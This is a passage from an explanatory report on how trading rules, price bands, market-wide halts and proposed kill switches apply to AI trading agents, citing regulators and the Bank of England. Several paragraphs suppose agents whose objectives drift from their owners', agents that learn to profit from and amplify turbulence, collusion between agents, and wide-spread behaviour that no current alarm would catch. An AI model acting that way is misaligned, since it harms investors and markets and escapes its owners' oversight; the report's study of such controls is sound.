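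Ordinary investors now have to choose between approval and speed too. By September, more than 150,000 customers of the US broker Robinhood had opened accounts for AI agents (Robinhood, 2026). Its new built-in agents need the customer's approval for each trade by default, but customers can turn that off at any time. Robinhood also plans to let the agents run strategies overnight. If approval is on, an order to sell at 2 a.m. may have to wait until the owner wakes up.

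## Rules that require alerts, pauses and off switches

Since January 2018, firms in the EU and UK that trade by algorithm have had to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem and be able to cancel all their orders immediately. The law lets each firm decide which market conditions count as a problem, so these duties protect an agent's owner only if the owner has already written down the range of conditions the agent was validated for.

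### Duties on trading firms

The EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard that the UK kept after Brexit. It covers all trading algorithms, so it applies to a language-model agent that trades shares. Firms must monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts that help staff spot unexpected trading. After an alert, the firm must act as soon as possible, if necessary by making an orderly withdrawal from the market. Article 12 also requires an off switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders, though the switch does not close positions the firm already holds.

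The five-second rule limits the time between an event and its alert, but it doesn't limit the detection delay for a change in volatility. In its introduction to the standard, the European Commission says alerts should identify signs of disorderly trading or a breach of the firm's own pre-trade limits, and a doubling of volatility is neither. A firm that monitors volatility with the CUSUM detector from the earlier example may therefore take nine days to notice the change and still appear to comply.

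Losses can also go unnoticed for longer than five seconds. The standard requires firms to assess their market and credit risk continuously, but ESMA's *“Continuous” assessment and monitoring of market and credit risk* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, accepts checks during the day or at the end of it, as appropriate. An agent that reaches its loss limit in two minutes could therefore stay over it for hours before the firm checks.

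The standard requires that an algorithm keep working in stressed markets and that staff be able to switch it off, but it lets the firm decide how much stress justifies a shutdown. The required stress test uses twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months. It checks that the software can handle the traffic but doesn't test whether its strategy works in a new regime.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, puts the main duty on brokers because customers' orders reach an exchange through them.

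| | EU and UK standard | US market access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers with access to an exchange, for their own and their customers' orders |
| Before an order goes out | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Limits on credit or capital, and checks for wrong prices, wrong sizes and duplicates |
| During trading | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds | Immediate reports of completed trades to surveillance staff |
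| In an emergency | Ability to cancel all orders at once | No explicit off switch |
| Left to the firm | The level of each limit, and the market conditions that should trigger a stop | The same |

Knight Capital, the broker whose program malfunctioned in August 2012, was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule. According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened that day. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. An off switch would have helped more, because staff could have used it to cancel the orders without understanding the fault.

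Recent changes have done little to settle which conditions should stop an algorithm. An EU directive that member states had to adopt by September 2025 requires exchanges to publish the principles behind their trading halts. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told Parliament in October 2026 that it was not asking for new powers over AI. It also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Reports of near-misses could eventually show how often firms' alarms fire and how much time staff then have to respond.

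### Price bands and market-wide halts

The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* also requires exchanges to watch members' orders individually and in total, limit how fast orders arrive, and raise their own alerts within five seconds. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone.

Regulators introduced price bands for individual US shares after the flash crash. For most large companies, the band is 5% on either side of the average trade price over the last five minutes, and it widens to 10% near the close. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

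Because the reference price follows the market, a steady fall may never reach the edge of the band. In such a fall, the five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago, and the exchange updates the reference only once the average has moved by 1%. The share therefore has to fall by about

(5% − 1%) / 2.5 minutes = 1.6% a minute

to reach the edge. The position in the first example, which lost 1% a minute, would therefore have fallen past its loss limit without any pause.

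Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close, regardless of how quickly it fell.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

These thresholds are much too wide to protect a single agent. By the first halt, a $10 million position in the index has lost $700,000, and an agent tested on daily moves of up to 2% has long been outside its validated range.

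### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% threshold, in force since 2013, first stopped the market in March 2020.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without harming it. The SEC made the system permanent the following year. The halts stopped all US exchanges together, which avoided the problem of May 2010, when futures paused while individual shares kept trading. The evidence that they calmed the market is weaker, because the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped on three of the four days, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

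The threshold stopped trading on only four of about 3,200 days between April 2013 and the end of 2025, or one day in 800. Even if all four halts had been unnecessary, the false alarm rate would have been close to the one per 1,000 days used to compare statistical detectors.

### Does a nearby threshold speed up selling?

Critics argue that trading halts pull prices towards the threshold that triggers them, which economists call the *magnet effect*. Suppose the index is down 6.5%, just short of the threshold, and a fund has to raise cash by noon. If the market halts, the fund can't sell for 15 minutes and may get a worse price afterwards, so it sells now. If enough funds do the same, their selling triggers the halt. In a model published by the economist Hui Chen and colleagues in 2024, investors who have borrowed to buy shares reduce their positions as a halt approaches, because they couldn't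 adjust them during it. This selling pushes prices down further and makes a halt more likely.

In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, it took about two minutes for the fall to reach 7%. Regulators suspended the rule that day, after four days of use. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US, so anyone who still wanted to sell had good reason to hurry before the market closed. But Chinese shares were also falling because of worries about the currency and the economy, so the halts may have caused only part of the rush.

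The US working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020, but three of its four cases could hardly have shown one because the market fell 7% within six minutes of opening. Prices approached the threshold over several hours only on 18 March. A proper test also needs a baseline, such as random price movements, under which an index down 6% would reach a 7% loss before returning to a 5% loss about half the time. A magnet effect would raise that share, but four halts are too few to measure the share reliably.

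The effect probably depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how many investors have to sell the same day. Trading agents could strengthen it if many of them were instructed to sell just before the 7% threshold.

### The Bank of England's question

Existing halts respond to price moves, regardless of the cause. In her speech *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether AI needs more than these halts. She warned that agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could amplify volatility under stress, particularly if their objectives drift from those their owners set. She called it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for all agent actions.

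The approval times in the last section support Breeden on that point for fast trading. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) also support Breeden. Consortium members, who are outside experts, thought human oversight may come under increasing strain as agents move from back offices to market-facing work.

Breeden asked, as a question for research, whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a market-wide off switch, though Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound further along than it was. In the same speech, she also suggested building public policy goals into the agents' own objectives.

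The Bank of England has said repeatedly that the danger is not yet here. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that April, the Bank said it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly". Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered agents' use in systemically important functions to be limited, but wanted safeguards to increase as agents gained authority. A survey by the Bank and the FCA found that, of the 105 firms that answered in full, 22% (about 23) had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% (about two) had agents with broad autonomy, though not all of these firms trade.

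In *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an outside member of the committee, described two ways in which firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024) summarises his concerns about markets becoming more correlated and models learning to amplify shocks. For instance, an agent might learn that it earns more in turbulent markets, and then trade in ways that make them more turbulent. Hall wanted firms to test such agents rigorously, and he warned that heads of trading would be responsible for what the agents did, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*.

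In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). His speech in November 2026 warned of collusion between agents, greater volatility and a threat to the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

These three dangers would need different alarms. Price-based halts respond to volatility if it is large enough, and a monitor of order-book depth could show liquidity disappearing. Agents that learned to keep bid-ask spreads wide would trigger neither, because prices would stay stable and there might be plenty of orders.

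### Simulating agents that trade alike

The Bank is studying herding with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers control the conditions and observe how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints. BIS also wants to test stress, uncertainty and possible interventions. The project was still under way in November 2026.

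Herding is hard to detect from inside a firm. Suppose each of N agents has a chance p of selling in any given minute, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The number that sell has a standard deviation of

√(N · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (N − 1) · ρ))

If 100 independent agents each have a 10% chance of selling in a given minute, an average of ten sell per minute, with a standard deviation of three. If the correlation between agents is 0.2, the average is still ten but the standard deviation rises to about 14, so minutes in which 40 agents sell at once are no longer rare. Each firm sees its own agent sell 10% of the time in both cases, so its monitoring doesn't detect the difference.

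The type of agent may matter as much as the number. In a talk, Bundesbank economist Kartik Anand described two kinds of simulated investors (IIM Bangalore, 2026). Those that learned by trial and error coordinated well, but withdrew their money excessively when there was a risk of default. Language-model investors worked out the logic of the situation but differed in their beliefs, which made them less coordinated and harder to predict. This weakens the assumption that language models will all sell together. It also means a halt designed for one kind of agent might fail with another.

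### The case against a market-wide off switch

An off switch could stop services that people need. If regulators ordered firms to disconnect a faulty model, they might also disable agents that use the same model to make payments. Regulators could avoid most of this disruption by acting at the exchange, which can reject orders without affecting payments. Halting trading causes other problems, though. During a halt, a fund that has to repay investors can't sell the shares it holds, but its lenders can still demand cash.

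The more serious difficulty seems to be that nobody has said what would trigger the switch. Breeden refers to a meltdown caused by faulty AI models, but regulators could not expect to identify a faulty model within minutes. They took almost five months to publish their account of what caused the flash crash. EU exchanges must be able to tell which orders come from algorithms, but that alone does not distinguish a language-model agent from a simple program, or a faulty agent from a sound one.

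A trigger could be based on a sudden rise in one-sided orders from many firms' algorithms combined with a fall in depth, whatever the cause. The record of VPIN, the order-flow alarm discussed earlier, suggests testing such a measure carefully before letting it stop a market. The authorities could first run it for a year or two without acting on it and count how often it would have stopped trading.

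Existing controls may address every danger that AI trading creates. A 7% fall halts the market whether people or agents caused it, and the EU standard already covers AI agents that trade by algorithm. These controls may well be enough today because so few autonomous agents are in use.

Trading halts based on a market index can miss heavy losses among a particular group of funds. In August 2007, quantitative funds lost heavily while the S&P 500 rose, so a market-wide threshold would not have triggered a halt. Trading halts also don't address the risk that AI agents could accelerate a bank run by moving customers' deposits at high speed, which Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described in CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. These gaps are a clearer reason to research new safeguards than to build a single off switch for all AI trading.

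### Who can stop an agent, a firm or a market

| What stops | Who decides | Signal | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The firm's software or staff | Any measure the firm chooses | Milliseconds if automatic, minutes to hours if a person decides |
| One firm | Its staff or its broker | Breached limits or disorderly trading | Immediate once someone decides, but Knight took 45 minutes |
| One US share | Exchange software | Quotes at the edge of the price band | 15 seconds |
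| The US stock market | Exchange software | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | Almost immediate once the index reaches the threshold |
| All AI trading | Nobody yet | None specified | Unknown |

Only the firm can stop an agent for leaving its validated range, because an exchange does not know what the firm tested. The firm can also stop one agent without stopping other traders. But if hundreds of firms set the same limit, their separate stops could drain liquidity, as such stops did in May 2010. An exchange can detect this, but a firm that sees only its own agent cannot.

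A market-wide halt also ends whether or not anyone has taken over from the agent. A fifteen-minute halt is shorter than AllPath's typical delay in approving an order, so an agent like that could resume trading before its owner replied. The EU standard has a better rule for a narrower case. If an algorithm repeats the same strategy more than a preset number of times, the system must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm could also require a designated member of staff to turn its agent back on after every market-wide halt.
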